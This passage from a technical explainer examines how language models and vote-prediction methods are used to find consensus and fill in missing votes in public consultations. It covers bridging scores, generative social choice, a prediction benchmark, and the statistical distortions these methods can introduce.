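The policies had majority support in every group, although the 15-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on vaccines is large for a text that the organisers designed to bridge divides. Support for individual clauses ranged from 63% to 95%. In the vaccine policy, 94% supported telling users to consult a medical professional. The clause on what to do when there is no medical consensus, which was the hard question in the first dialogue, had 64% support, the lowest in that policy.

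The participants were also unusually keen on AI. In the group that voted on medical advice, 31% were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 10% in a Pew Research Center survey. Among the excited participants, 87% supported the policy, compared with 54% of the concerned ones. Reweighting the votes to match Pew's figures would lower overall support from 75% to about 66%.

It is hard to tell how much the inferred votes and bridging scores contributed to these results, because nobody voted on a comparison policy, such as one GPT-4 had written without public input. Many Americans might support any sensible set of guidelines. Although the final vote can expose a clause that people dislike, it can't restore a popular idea that the software discarded in the first dialogue because it wrongly predicted that one group would object.

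### Dialogues between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

Between April and July 2024, the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organisations, used a similar process during a war. The organisers defined three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Each group first held its own dialogue, with around 100 participants in total. About 120 people then joined a common dialogue in Hebrew, Arabic and English.

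The software again inferred the missing votes. The organisers kept any reply that did well enough on either the lowest-group score or a score based on the Community Notes model. Konya and colleagues explain that with many demographic groups, the lowest-group score alone could exclude a reply that bridges the main divide because one subgroup is predicted, "perhaps incorrectly", to disagree with it. Using both scores reduces this risk, though both rely on the same sparse votes.

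GPT-4 condensed the selected replies into a few clear statements within hours, whereas such negotiations can take months. Native speakers checked the wording, and Israeli and Palestinian reviewers had to approve the statements before the final vote. All participants could vote on every statement, and the results included no inferred votes.

| Statement | Lowest share in any group that agreed (from votes) |
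|---|---|
| Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% |
| Include civil society in peacebuilding discussions | 94% |
| An immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages | 92% |
| Recognise both sides' trauma | 90% |
| End the occupation and settlement expansion | 84% |

The table shows five of the ten statements that the organisers published, and the other five had between 92% and 93%. Participants also ranked the statements. A first place was worth 1 point, a second place 1/2 and a third place 1/3, and the organisers averaged the results so that each group counted equally whatever its size. The ceasefire and hostage release scored 0.88 out of 1 among the demands to world leaders, so about three-quarters or more of the participants, averaged across the groups, must have ranked it first.

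All the participants had already chosen to work for peace, so these figures, which are high for such a bitter conflict, can't be taken to represent the views of Israelis and Palestinians in general. With about 120 people in three groups, the smallest group had at most around 40 members, so one person's vote could change its approval rate by at least 2.5 points. To prevent misuse, the organisers didn't publish separate figures for each side, so the gaps between the groups are unknown. They also published only the statements they intended for outside audiences, so it is unknown how many others failed.

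Konya and colleagues acknowledge that bridging scores tend to favour vague statements, because it is easier to agree on recognising trauma than on the terms of a peace deal. Some of the most useful progress came from conversation instead of scoring. The Israeli Jewish group's red lines included any justification of the attack of 7 October 2023, but others worried that this would stop people discussing why it had happened. Israeli and Palestinian organisers met and agreed that claiming the attack was morally right would cross the line but explaining its causes would not.

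### A statement for each large group

An organiser can choose several statements that together represent the range of opinion, instead of looking for one that everyone can accept. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) developed a procedure for this in *Generative Social Choice*, and it isn't limited to statements that participants have written. It uses a language model to answer two kinds of query. For a generative query, the model writes a new statement that suits a given number of people. For a discriminative query, it predicts how highly a particular person would rate a particular statement.

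For 100 people and a list of five statements, the procedure has three steps:

1. Ask for the statement whose 20th-highest rating among the remaining people is as high as possible.
2. Predict each remaining person's rating of it, and assign it to the 20 people with the highest ratings.
3. Set these 20 people aside, and repeat with the rest until everyone has a statement.

If both kinds of query are perfectly accurate, the list satisfies a condition called balanced justified representation. This means that each statement represents 20 people and that, for any rating level, such as 5, no group of 20 or more people would all rate some possible statement at that level or higher while all rating their own assigned statements below it.

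If such a group existed, all its members would still be present at the start of the round in which the procedure first set one of them aside. At least 20 people would therefore rate some statement 5 or higher. The generative query must have found a statement at least as good, and everyone assigned to it would rate it 5 or higher, including the member of the group. The group would then have no complaint. But this argument needs only one satisfied member, so the guarantee doesn't mean that most members of a large group will like their statement.

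The generative query also has to cover enough people at once. Fish and colleagues prove that for 100 people and five statements, no procedure can guarantee representation if each query covers at most 16 people. Random samples can be enough if people's preferences are not too complicated. The required sample size doesn't depend on population size, but it can still be large. If opinions vary along three dimensions and the unstated constant in their bound is 1, five statements require samples of about 12,000 people to keep the chance of failure at one in a million.

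### What people thought of the statements

Fish and colleagues tested the procedure on opinions about abortion in August 2024. They asked 100 Americans to describe their views in their own words and to rate five example statements on a scale from 0 to 6. GPT-4o then predicted each rating from the person's written answers and their ratings of the other four statements. Its average error was 0.93 points, and when two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. The median participant spent 26 minutes writing, so GPT-4o had far more information about each person than the few votes a consultation usually collects.

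The procedure produced three statements in favour of abortion rights, one against, and one expressing discomfort with abortion but support for it being legal in cases of special hardship. Another 100 Americans rated these statements, along with five that GPT-4o had written from a single prompt containing all the original participants' answers. Fish and colleagues assigned 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible.

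| | Full procedure | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the assigned statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People whose view it captured "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| Largest group with reason to prefer a statement from the other list | 5 | 9 |

These figures show that five statements can represent most people well on this topic, but the list from a single prompt did almost as well. Violating the condition would take a group of 20, and neither list came close, though each was tested only against the other list's five statements. The figures and the assignment of people to statements both used people's own ratings, so they didn't test whether GPT-4o could have predicted which statement suited each person.

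### What remains of the guarantee when predictions are wrong

*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) extends the procedure to allow for errors. It also limits the list's total number of words instead of the number of statements, and gives each view space in proportion to its support. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite view, the majority view gets nine-tenths of the words, because two statements of equal length would be misleading.

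Their guarantee depends on four numbers:

- β is the largest error in any predicted rating.
- δ is how far people's ratings of a generated statement may fall short of the requested level.
- γ is the share of the possible supporters that the generated statement attracts.
- μ is the fraction of the permitted length that the language model effectively makes use of.

With these errors, the guarantee covers only groups that are 1/(γμ) times as large as before. It also rules out a complaint only if every member's assigned statement falls short by more than

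2β + δ

rating levels. The prediction error counts twice because one error can hide a group's support for a good statement, while another can make a bad match look good. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no procedure can guarantee a smaller shortfall.

Suppose predictions are never off by more than one level, so β = 1, and the generated statements attract 80% of the possible supporters, with no other errors. A group then needs 25 members instead of 20, and its complaint counts only if the members' assigned statements fall short by more than two levels. If one prediction could be off by three levels, the permitted shortfall would be six levels, which is the whole range on a scale from 0 to 6, so the guarantee would rule out nothing. The average error of 0.93 in the abortion survey therefore does not show that the guarantee is useful there, because β depends on the largest error. In simulations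 with random errors, the lists were much better than the guarantee required.

A language model may also make systematic errors. Boehmer and colleagues' software clusters embeddings of what people wrote to find those who are likely to agree. But Blair and colleagues found that embeddings can place opposite opinions close together if the wording is similar. A cluster could then contain people who disagree, and a statement written for the whole cluster might not suit anyone in it.

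Boehmer and colleagues tested their software on drug reviews and on comments from a Polis conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. A separate GPT-4o prompt, rather than the people who wrote these texts, rated the results. Its ratings had a relatively low correlation with the predictions that the software had used, which came from another prompt to the same model, so at least one of the two prompts must often be wrong about what people think. According to these ratings, the software did better than four simpler methods. But 5% to 19% of the alternative statements the researchers checked still gave some group reason to complain.

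Fish and colleagues suggest a "trust, but verify" safeguard for important decisions. Participants would vote on the final list and on statements that other participants had written, and the organiser would adopt the list only if none of those statements revealed a group with reason to complain. The check uses real votes instead of predictions, but it can't detect a better statement that nobody has written.

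### One shared statement or several

In the example with statements X and Y, suppose the language model can write a statement that everyone in group A fully endorses and another that everyone in group B fully endorses, but none that satisfies both groups. A list of five statements would then include three that express A's view and two that express B's. Choosing by lowest-group score would select only Y, which 45% of people in each group don't approve of. The list is better for reporting what people think, but a parliament that has to adopt one policy may prefer Y because it can't do much with contradictory statements.

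The two methods also protect different minorities. A list of five statements protects any 20 people out of 100 who agree with one another, even if the organiser never thought of them as a group. A lowest-group score can miss such people if they are spread evenly across ages, religions and parties. The list guarantees nothing to five people with an unusual view, but a lowest-group score can give them a veto if the organiser counts them as a group.

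*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose a single statement without naming any groups beforehand. It uses the proportional veto core, an idea from 1981, in which a group that makes up 40% of the population can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 60% of the possible alternatives to it. A smaller group would need to prefer a larger share of the alternatives. Group B could therefore block X if its members dislike X enough.

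The set of possible alternatives depends on the language model that generates them. If a model produced 99 neutral statements for every one that insulted a minority, that minority could block the insult even if it made up just 2% of the population. A model that mostly produced insults would leave the same people with little protection. Chooi and colleagues have tested the method only on preferences that ChatGPT simulated.

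The same set of winners may sometimes both connect groups and represent them well. *Selecting Interlacing Committees* (Dong, Bullinger and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a set of winners connects voters, and finds trade-offs between this and other goals such as proportionality. One of its measures counts the pairs of voters who both approve of the same winner. *Bridging in Participatory Budgeting* (Neoh, Chooi and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to 338 real votes on how to spend public money, each with at most 13 projects. In most of these votes, at least one affordable set of projects connected as many pairs as possible and also gave as many voters as possible a project they approved of, but standard voting rules often didn't select such a set.

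This is encouraging, but counting pairs is a weaker test of common ground than the lowest-group score. Statement X connects 1,770 pairs of people, all within group A, while statement Y connects 1,485 pairs, 726 of which link someone in A with someone in B. Counting pairs would rank X above Y, even though no one in group B supports X.

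## Whether accurate predictions preserve the collective picture

Lowest-group scores and lists of representative statements both rely on predicted opinions. A model can predict most votes correctly and still get the approval rates wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out while errors in the same direction add up. Write a for the share of people a model wrongly counts as agreeing with a statement, and d for the share it wrongly counts as disagreeing. Then

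accuracy = 1 − (a + d)

error in the approval rate = a − d

If 12.5% of all predictions are false agreements and another 12.5% are missed agreements, accuracy is 75% and the predicted approval rate is exactly right. If all the errors are missed agreements, accuracy is still 75%, but predicted approval is 25 points too low. Lequeu and colleagues give a more extreme example in their benchmark, where the model predicts 75% of the held-out votes correctly but puts a popular statement's approval rate at 40% instead of 80%. At least 40% of the predictions for that statement must be wrong, so the model has to do better on other statements. For example, error rates of 40% and 10% on two statements with equally many votes would average 25%.

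### Fourteen consultations

The benchmark covers seven consultations from Polis, three from Remesh and four from Make.org. They range in size from 126 people, in a Polis conversation on the future of Bowling Green, to 54,421, in Eurhope. For each consultation, Lequeu and colleagues randomly assigned 70% of the votes to training, 15% to choosing the models' settings and 15% to testing. Because they split the data by vote, most test votes come from people and statements that also appear in the training data, so the benchmark provides little evidence about cold starts, where the person or statement is new to the model.

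The methods differ in what they would use to predict Ben's vote on a European army.

| Method | Basis for the prediction |
|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering by user | votes on the army by people who usually vote like Ben |
| Collaborative filtering by statement | Ben's votes on statements that drew similar votes |
| Nearest neighbour | Ben's vote on the statement with the most similar embedding |
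| Factorization machine | latent factors learned from votes alone |
| STUMP | latent factors, with the statement's computed from its wording |
| SBGCL | a neural network trained on the links between people and the statements they support or oppose |
| Qwen3-8B | a prompt listing Ben's past votes |

The results for Qwen3-8B cover only the three consultations with demographic data.

### How the benchmark measures distortion

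For predictions about individuals, the benchmark uses balanced accuracy:

(TPR + TNR) / 2

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real agreements that the model predicts as agreements. The true negative rate (TNR) is the corresponding share for disagreements.

The approval-rate hit ratio concerns whole statements. For each statement, Lequeu and colleagues use the real votes to calculate a 95% confidence interval for its approval rate. The hit ratio is the share of statements whose approval rate in the completed table falls inside that interval. They use the Wilson interval, which works better than the usual formula when there are few votes. If a share p̂ of n votes are agreements and z is 1.96, the interval is

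( p̂ + z²/2n ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

This gives a range of 53% to 66% for a statement with 60% approval from 204 votes, and 44% to 97% for one with five agreements out of six.

Consensus distortion measures errors in the approval rates of groups, such as supporters of different parties. For each statement, it takes the error for the group where the model does worst:

max over groups | predicted approval − real approval |

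A consultation's score is the average over its statements. Lequeu and colleagues use the largest error because misrepresenting one group is enough to create a false impression of consensus. They estimate real approval from the held-out votes.

Community stability measures whether people who voted alike still form the same clusters after the model fills in the table. Lequeu and colleagues take the participants with at least ten votes, cluster them by their real votes, and then cluster them again into the same number of groups using the completed table. They compare the two results with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical clusters and about 0 for clusters that match no better than chance.

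There are also two fairness measures. One is the balanced accuracy for the group with the worst predictions. The other is the equalized odds ratio:

min( lowest TPR / highest TPR, lowest FPR / highest FPR )

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real disagreements that the model predicts as agreements. The ratio uses the lowest and highest rates across groups. A ratio of 1 means that the model makes each kind of error at the same rate in every group.

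### More accurate models did not distort less

SBGCL had the highest balanced accuracy but came fifth on the hit ratio and community stability and sixth on consensus distortion. Collaborative filtering also predicted votes well, despite involving no training, but did worst on almost all the distortion and fairness measures. The exception was community stability, where its average of 22.9 was the best, on a scale where 100 means identical clusters. Nearest neighbour, by contrast, had limited balanced accuracy and the lowest community stability, but good hit ratios and low consensus distortion.

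Lequeu and colleagues consider STUMP the best compromise because it was only slightly less accurate than SBGCL but distorted the results much less. The ordinary factorization machine, which ignores wording, had the lowest average consensus distortion, at 21.7 points. No model, including Qwen3-8B, clearly beat the others overall, and none reached a hit ratio of 0.95 on any consultation.

Across all combinations of model and consultation, balanced accuracy explained 5% of the variation in the hit ratio (R² = 0.05), 14% in community stability and 13% in consensus distortion between political groups. These regressions mix differences between models with differences between consultations. For example, a completed table can hit a confidence interval based on six votes much more easily than one based on 600, however good the model is. Accuracy might therefore predict distortion better within a single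 consultation than these figures suggest.

The hit ratios below 0.95 are stronger evidence of a problem. If votes were a random sample, even a perfectly completed table would put only about 95% of approval rates inside their intervals, so its hit ratio would fall slightly below 0.95 on some consultations by chance, but not on all 14.

### When a probability becomes a vote

Some of this failure may come from how the benchmark turns predictions into votes. If everyone has a 60% chance of agreeing with a statement, rounding each probability to the more likely vote turns 60% approval into 100%. Drawing each vote at random with a 60% chance of "agree" would keep the approval rate close to 60%, but it would get only 52% of individual votes right (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) instead of 60%.

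Rounding can also reverse a majority. If 70 people have a 60% chance of agreeing and 30 have a 10% chance, the expected approval rate is 45%, but rounding each person's prediction to a yes or no gives 70%.

The benchmark rounds its predictions, since its completed tables contain only agreements and disagreements. STUMP and the factorization machine produce probabilities, which need a cut-off to become votes. The paper's main text doesn't state the cut-off, though 0.5 is the usual choice.

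Nearest neighbour copies a vote that the person cast on another statement, so it doesn't round. If 60% of people agreed with that statement, about 60% of the copied votes will be agreements. This may be why its estimates of approval rates were comparatively good even though its predictions about individuals were not.

Rounding can cause large errors even when most of the table is filled. The German consultation on taxation has only 25 statements, and its 1,050 participants cast 62% of all possible votes, or about 648 per statement. Suppose 60% of the voters support a statement and the model gives each of the other 402 participants a 60% chance of supporting it. Rounding would count all 402 as supporters and raise approval in the completed table to 75%, far outside the confidence interval of about 56% to 64%.

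Choosing a model by balanced accuracy can make this worse. If a share π of all votes are agreements, balanced accuracy is highest when the model predicts agreement only where its probability exceeds π, rather than 0.5. In a consultation where 80% of votes are agreements, a statement that everyone has a 70% chance of supporting would then get no predicted agreements, whereas a cut-off of 0.5 would predict that everyone agrees. Lequeu and colleagues kept the version of each trained model with the highest balanced accuracy on the validation votes, which may have favoured versions that predict too many disagreements.

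Yeste and Rosso (2026) measured the effect of cut-offs on real data in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*. Their software detects which of 19 values, such as security or achievement, each sentence of a news article or party manifesto appeals to. They compared its counts with expert labels for 14,569 sentences. The software found 39% too few appeals to values with a cut-off of 0.5, and 28% too many with a cut-off tuned for the best classification score. When each value had its own cut-off, set so that the software applied the label as often as the experts did, the total was within 1% of the experts' total and the classification score was almost the same. In consultations, where agreement is usually more common than disagreement, a cut-off of 0.5 would tend to miss disagreements.

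Prompted language models have a similar problem, since a single answer leaves out the model's uncertainty. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that language models were no better than simple statistical methods at predicting individual survey answers, but gave good aggregate results when prompted for a full distribution of answers. On one survey, the gap between predicted and real distributions was about 0.04 with such prompts and 0.23 to 0.38 with another style of prompt (0 means identical). According to *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), simulated answers vary less than real answers and use fewer of the options. Asking Qwen3-8B for a probability instead of a 1 or a 0 might therefore improve its estimates of approval rates without improving its predictions about Ben.

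### Equal errors can hide real differences

A model can treat all groups equally and still make them look more alike than they are. Suppose 80% of group A and 40% of group B support a statement. In both groups, the model recognises 80% of agreements and mistakes 40% of disagreements for agreements. Its equalized odds ratio is therefore a perfect 1. The predicted approval rates are

group A: 0.8 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 72%

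group B: 0.8 × 40% + 0.4 × 60% = 56%

The real difference is 40 points, but the predicted one is only 16. When error rates are the same in both groups,

predicted difference = (TPR − FPR) × real difference

Since FPR is 1 − TNR, the factor TPR − FPR equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. The model in this example has a balanced accuracy of 70%, so the difference shrinks to 40% of its real size. At 80%, it would shrink to 60%. Higher balanced accuracy therefore preserves more of the difference, but even a model that does well by this measure can make a deep division look mild.

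The same errors distort differences between statements. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) gives the only approval rate at which counting predicted votes is unbiased:

(1 − TNR) / (2 − TPR − TNR)

In the example this is 67%. The model would predict 76% support for a statement that actually has 90%, and 48% for one that has 20%, so an unpopular idea would look controversial. These calculations assume the same error rates for every statement. In practice, rounding can push some statements towards 0% or 100% and pull others towards the middle.

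Lequeu and colleagues describe an extreme case in which two groups hold opposite views on two statements and the model predicts 50% support for everything. The fairness measures do not detect this error, because the predictions are equally bad for both groups. Consensus distortion would detect it if there were enough real votes to measure the distortion.

### One held-out vote per statement

Two of the three consultations with demographic data come from Remesh and have about six votes per statement. Holding out 15% leaves an average of 0.9 test votes per statement across all groups combined. When a statement has just one test vote, approval in that voter's group can only be 0% or 100%. Consensus distortion is then 100 points if the model predicted the vote wrongly and 0 otherwise, so its average over many such statements is the model's error rate.

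The taxation consultation has about 97 test votes per statement. Suppose these are split equally among four political groups, and a model predicts 75% of votes correctly, with errors equally likely in either direction. The error in each group's approval rate then has a standard deviation of about 10 points, and the largest of the four errors averages about 15 points. This model does not systematically overestimate or underestimate any group's approval, so with thousands of test votes per statement its consensus distortion would be close to zero.

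On Remesh statements with one test vote, the same model would have a consensus distortion of 25 points. Its average over the three consultations would be about 22 points, close to the benchmark's best score of 21.7. A model without any systematic distortion could therefore get a score of this size. This calculation doesn't estimate how much of the real figure is noise, because the 75% accuracy and the four groups are invented. Lequeu and colleagues also include only "eligible" statements, which may exclude those with very few votes.

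With so few votes, rounded predictions can even score better than correct probabilities. Suppose a group's true approval rate is 70% and the test contains one vote from it. A model that predicts 70% is off by 30 points if the person agrees and by 70 if they disagree, an average of 42. A model that predicts 100% is right if the person agrees and off by 100 points if they disagree, an average of 30. Replacing rounded votes with correct probabilities could therefore increase the measured consensus distortion on Remesh.

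Measures based on the worst group, or on the gap between the best and worst groups, are particularly sensitive to noise. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that these measures exaggerate differences between groups. In one simulation, a model was equally accurate in 100 groups of 50 people, but the usual 95% intervals for the variance between groups never included the true value, zero. On US census data, a classifier's true positive rates appeared to differ by race and age, but these differences were no longer statistically significant after a correction for noise.

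The equalized odds ratio has this bias too. The consultation on campus protests has 6,066 votes, so its test set has about 910. If a fifth of these were disagreements, five religious groups of equal size would have about 36 disagreements each. If the model mistook 40% of disagreements for agreements in every group, the measured rates would typically range from about 30% to 50% by chance, for a ratio of about 0.6, even though the true rates are equal. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) also finds that small samples can exaggerate or hide such differences.

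The community stability score of 22.9 is low, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how stable the original clusters were. Two participants with the same views may end up in different clusters because they voted on different statements, and filling in the missing votes removes that difference. Some of the original clusters may therefore reflect which statements people happened to see, and a good model should not preserve those. Using the same votes doesn't ensure the same clusters either. When Gelauff recomputed the number of groups in Polis conversations from the final votes, it rose in 33 conversations and fell in nine.

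### Whether the observed votes are a fair sample

The hit ratio treats the votes on each statement as a random sample of the votes all participants would have cast. If the sample is biased, a model that corrects the bias gets a worse score than one that reproduces it. A program that fills each statement's column with random votes at the observed approval rate would have a nearly perfect hit ratio, even though its predictions would ignore all differences between participants.

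Polis doesn't collect a random sample of the whole table. Gelauff derived the formula for a statement's priority from the source code:

priority = [ (1 − p)(E + 1)a · (1 + 8 · 2^(−S/5)) ]²

Here S is the number of votes, and a and p are the shares of agreements and passes, adjusted so that both start at one half for a new statement. E measures how far the statement lies from the centre of the opinion map. The last factor makes statements with few votes more likely to appear. If two statements have the same E and ten votes each, one that everyone supported is 121 times as likely to appear next as one that everyone opposed. After 30 votes each, it is 961 times as likely. The formula applied from 2018 to March 2025 and has applied again since July 2026. In between, a bug made all statements equally likely to appear.

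This does not necessarily bias the approval rate of any particular statement, because its priority at a given moment is the same for all participants. But it can delay the correction of an unlucky early result. Suppose two statements each have 50% support, but the first three voters agree with one and disagree with the other. If E is the same for both, the statement they agreed with is now 16 times as likely to appear, so it soon collects enough votes for its approval rate to return to about 50%. The other may stay at 0% for a long time. Low approval rates based on few votes are therefore partly due to chance, and a model that predicts higher approval for such statements may be right.

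Polis automatically records a statement's author as agreeing with it, so some votes in the data were never actually cast. Gelauff used authors' other votes to predict their opinions of their own statements, and predicted disagreement for 18.5% of the 6,980 statements with enough data. These predictions are uncertain, but people do sometimes submit statements they oppose, perhaps to see how others react. If automatic votes remain in the test data, a correct prediction of an author's real opinion can be counted as an error.

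The held-out votes also overrepresent people who vote a lot. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025) reports that in Polis data, often up to a third of voters respond to only one statement, frequently their own, while a few people vote on hundreds. Someone with 200 votes has 200 times as much influence on measured accuracy as someone with one. Most empty cells belong to people who left early, so a random split of the existing votes can't show how well a model predicts their opinions.

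### Separating the model's errors from the measurement's

Researchers could measure the effect of rounding by calculating approval rates from summed probabilities and comparing them with the rates from rounded votes. The probabilities have to be calibrated, meaning that about 60% of votes with a predicted probability of 60% are agreements. Yeste and Rosso found that averaging calibrated probabilities gave correct overall totals but shrank differences between manifestos and news to 66% of their real size, and differences between languages to 37%. A model with little information about a group tends to predict something close to the overall average for it, so correct totals don't guarantee accurate comparisons between groups.

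If error rates are known, researchers can undo the shrinkage:

corrected approval = (predicted approval − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For group A in the example above, this gives (72% − 40%) / 40% = 80%, the correct figure. If the predicted rate were 30%, the result would be −25%. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) warns that such corrections can produce impossible shares like this one. The correction also assumes that error rates are the same in all groups. Yeste and Rosso's classifier made different errors in manifestos and news, and corrections of this type exaggerated the differences between the two by a factor of 2.6 to 3.9.

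Correcting each group's predictions with its own real votes worked better in tests. Suppose a model predicts 64% approval in group C. On 40 held-out votes from the group, it predicts 62% approval, but real approval is 52%. The corrected estimate is 64 − 10 = 54%, with a standard error of up to about eight points. With about 58 labelled documents per language, a correction like this found 86% of the clear differences between languages, compared with 49% for simple counts. With about six per language, it did worse than simple counts. Remesh consultations with one held-out vote per statement have too few votes to correct each statement separately for each group.

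To estimate how much consensus distortion to expect from noise, researchers could simulate votes from the model's probabilities, treat them as the held-out votes, calculate the distortion, and repeat this many times. The average is what the model would score if all its probabilities were correct, so only a score well above it is evidence of systematic distortion. For community stability, they could split each person's real votes in half, cluster the participants separately on each half, and see how well the two sets of clusters match. If they match no better than the clusters before and after completion do, researchers could conclude little about the model from the low stability.

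The benchmark should also include simple baselines, such as predicting each statement's average approval for everyone. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a similar baseline to evaluate language models that simulated a Korean experiment on buying instant noodles. The models reproduced the broad differences between experimental conditions, but for the number of packs bought, none matched the distribution of real answers better than the baseline, which ignored the conditions.

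The taxation consultation would allow a more direct test. Its participants cast about 15 votes each on average, so researchers could train a model on five votes from each participant and test it on the other ten. That would leave roughly 430 test votes per statement instead of 97. In the example with four political groups and 75% accuracy, the distortion expected from noise would fall from about 15 points to 7.

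## Missing answers, uncertainty and strategic reporting

A model could do well on such a test and still get public opinion wrong, because the test votes come only from people who chose to vote. A defensible estimate of an approval rate must also account for why the other votes are missing, how uncertain the guesses are, and whether people answered sincerely.

### Why cells are empty

In this example, half of 1,000 people support a tax on air travel and half oppose it. Support is 70% among the 500 people under 25 and 30% among the 500 who are 25 or older. In each row of the table, 400 of the 1,000 people vote.

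| Chance of voting | Agree | Disagree | Approval among voters | After weighting by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% for everyone | 200 | 200 | 50% | 50% |
| 60% for the young, 20% for the old | 240 | 160 | 60% | 50% |
| 60% for supporters, 20% for opponents | 300 | 100 | 75% | 72% |

If everyone is equally likely to vote, the answers are missing completely at random, and the only effect is a smaller sample. If age determines who votes, the answers are missing at random, a confusing term which means that something the organiser has observed explains the gaps. Giving the two age groups equal weight then corrects the estimate. If opponents skip the statement because they oppose it, the answers are missing not at random. Weighting by age helps a little, since age and opinion are related, but the estimate is still 22 points too high.

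A latent factor model makes a similar adjustment using people's other votes instead of their age. If opponents of the tax have also voted against other climate measures, the model will predict that many of the missing votes would be against it. The model can't correct for anything those other votes don't reveal. A test on held-out votes wouldn't expose the problem, because about three-quarters of those votes would be agreements and a model that predicted 75% approval would look accurate.

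An organiser can't tell from the votes alone, because they would also see 300 agreements and 100 disagreements if 75% of people really supported the tax and everyone was equally likely to vote. Without any assumption about the 600 missing votes, true approval could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. The direction of the error is also hard to guess. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), Community Notes contributors disproportionately rate content they disagree with, which would make approval look too low rather than too high.

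Skipped statements can still help to predict other answers. *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) explains that predictions can be consistent even when some inputs are missing for reasons tied to their values. One way is to fit a separate model for each pattern of gaps, so that knowing someone skipped the tax statement can help predict their opinion of night trains. This doesn't help when the skipped answer is the one the organiser wants to know.

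### Filling in the table more than once

Statisticians use the word imputation for filling in missing answers in a way that keeps later analyses valid. The standard method, multiple imputation, fills in the table several times with different plausible answers, analyses each completed table and combines the results. With m completed tables, the variance of the combined estimate is

W + (1 + 1/m) · B

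where W is the ordinary sampling variance, averaged over the tables, and B is the variance between the tables' estimates. Suppose five completed tables of 1,000 people put approval at 59%, 60%, 62%, 64% and 65%. The average is 62%, W is about 2.4 and B is 6.5, in squared percentage points. The total is 2.4 + 1.2 × 6.5 = 10.2, for a standard error of 3.2 points. An organiser who filled in the table once and treated the guesses as real votes would report a standard error of only 1.5 points. (The tables that Bilich and colleagues drew from their posterior distribution could serve as multiple imputations.)

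Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, tested how well language models fill in missing survey answers. They imputed over 5 million answers in four surveys: a US opinion panel, a US health survey and two German election surveys. The main comparison used 140 questions from the US opinion panel. For each question, they took 500 respondents, deleted half of the answers and had each method fill them in. They then estimated from the completed data how strongly the opinion was related to political ideology, and checked whether the 95% confidence interval contained the value for the whole pool of respondents. A good method's intervals should contain that value about 95% of the time.

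The study compared six open-weight language models with statistical methods for filling in missing answers. MICE PMM predicts a missing answer by regression, finds people with similar predictions who did answer, and copies one of their real answers. MICE Forest uses decision trees, and TabPFN-3 is a neural network pretrained on tables. The language models did best when they were given the answers of the most similar respondents and had to give a probability for each option. The software then drew an answer at random according to those probabilities.

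| Method | Missing completely at random | Missing at random | Missing not at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| MICE PMM | 95.7% | 95.4% | 88.4% |
| TabPFN-3 | 94.3% | 88.6% | 86.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 100 similar respondents | 90.6% | 88.2% | 87.5% |
| MICE Forest | 80.0% | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, no other respondents | 76.3% | 65.1% | 77.8% |
| No imputation, incomplete records dropped | 95.7% | 91.4% | 88.6% |

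The percentages show coverage, which is how often the intervals contained the right value. With 100 similar respondents in the prompt, gpt-oss-120b had about the same median error as MICE PMM and TabPFN-3, but lower coverage than MICE PMM. Holtdirk and colleagues attribute such shortfalls to biased estimates rather than overly narrow intervals, based on repeated runs with another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on two questions. Coverage for gpt-oss-120b also varied by topic, falling to 78% on both German election surveys, where MICE PMM stayed at 96% or higher. Each gpt-oss-120b run took about 15 minutes on powerful graphics processors, while the statistical methods took one to seven seconds. None of the language models had more than 120 billion parameters, so stronger ones might do better.

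Dropping the incomplete records worked almost as well as the best imputation. This can happen because Holtdirk and colleagues estimated the slope of a line, which can stay correct even if people with some opinions answer less often than others. The tax example shows that such differences in response make an approval rate wrong. The 88% in the last column is therefore not evidence that MICE PMM would estimate approval rates correctly when opponents don't answer.

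Their results on the distribution of answers are more relevant to approval rates. When answers were missing not at random, language models that had seen none of the other respondents' answers came closest to the true distribution. All the methods that learned from the observed answers reproduced the distortion in them. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest using the language model's prior to choose scenarios for a sensitivity analysis, but they don't recommend relying on it, since nobody can verify that either. In the tax example, approval is 75% if the non-voters are like the voters, 63% if their support is 20 points lower, and 51% if it is 40 points lower. Publishing all three figures would show how much the result depends on the non-voters.

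### Why the best predictor can be a poor imputer

As the previous section showed, rounding each prediction to the more likely answer gets the most individual votes right but distorts approval rates. It can also exaggerate the difference between groups. Suppose 70% of people on the left and 30% on the right support a statement, and half the answers are missing in both groups. A model given only each person's side would fill in "agree" for everyone on the left and "disagree" for everyone on the right. In the completed table, approval is 85% on the left and 15% on the right, so the gap has grown from 40 points to 70.

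In real data, MICE Forest had the best macro-F1, a common score for predictions, when answers were missing completely at random or at random, but its intervals were among the worst. Holtdirk and colleagues also ranked 84 ways of prompting Qwen3-30B-A3B, once by how well they predicted answers and once by the quality of the resulting estimates. The rank correlation was at most 0.32 for accuracy and macro-F1, and close to zero or negative when answers were missing not at random. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, better predictions tended to go with better estimates, so whether the two conflict depends on the model. An organiser who wants approval rates or differences between groups should still choose a model by testing how well it estimates them.

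### Correcting predictions with a random sample

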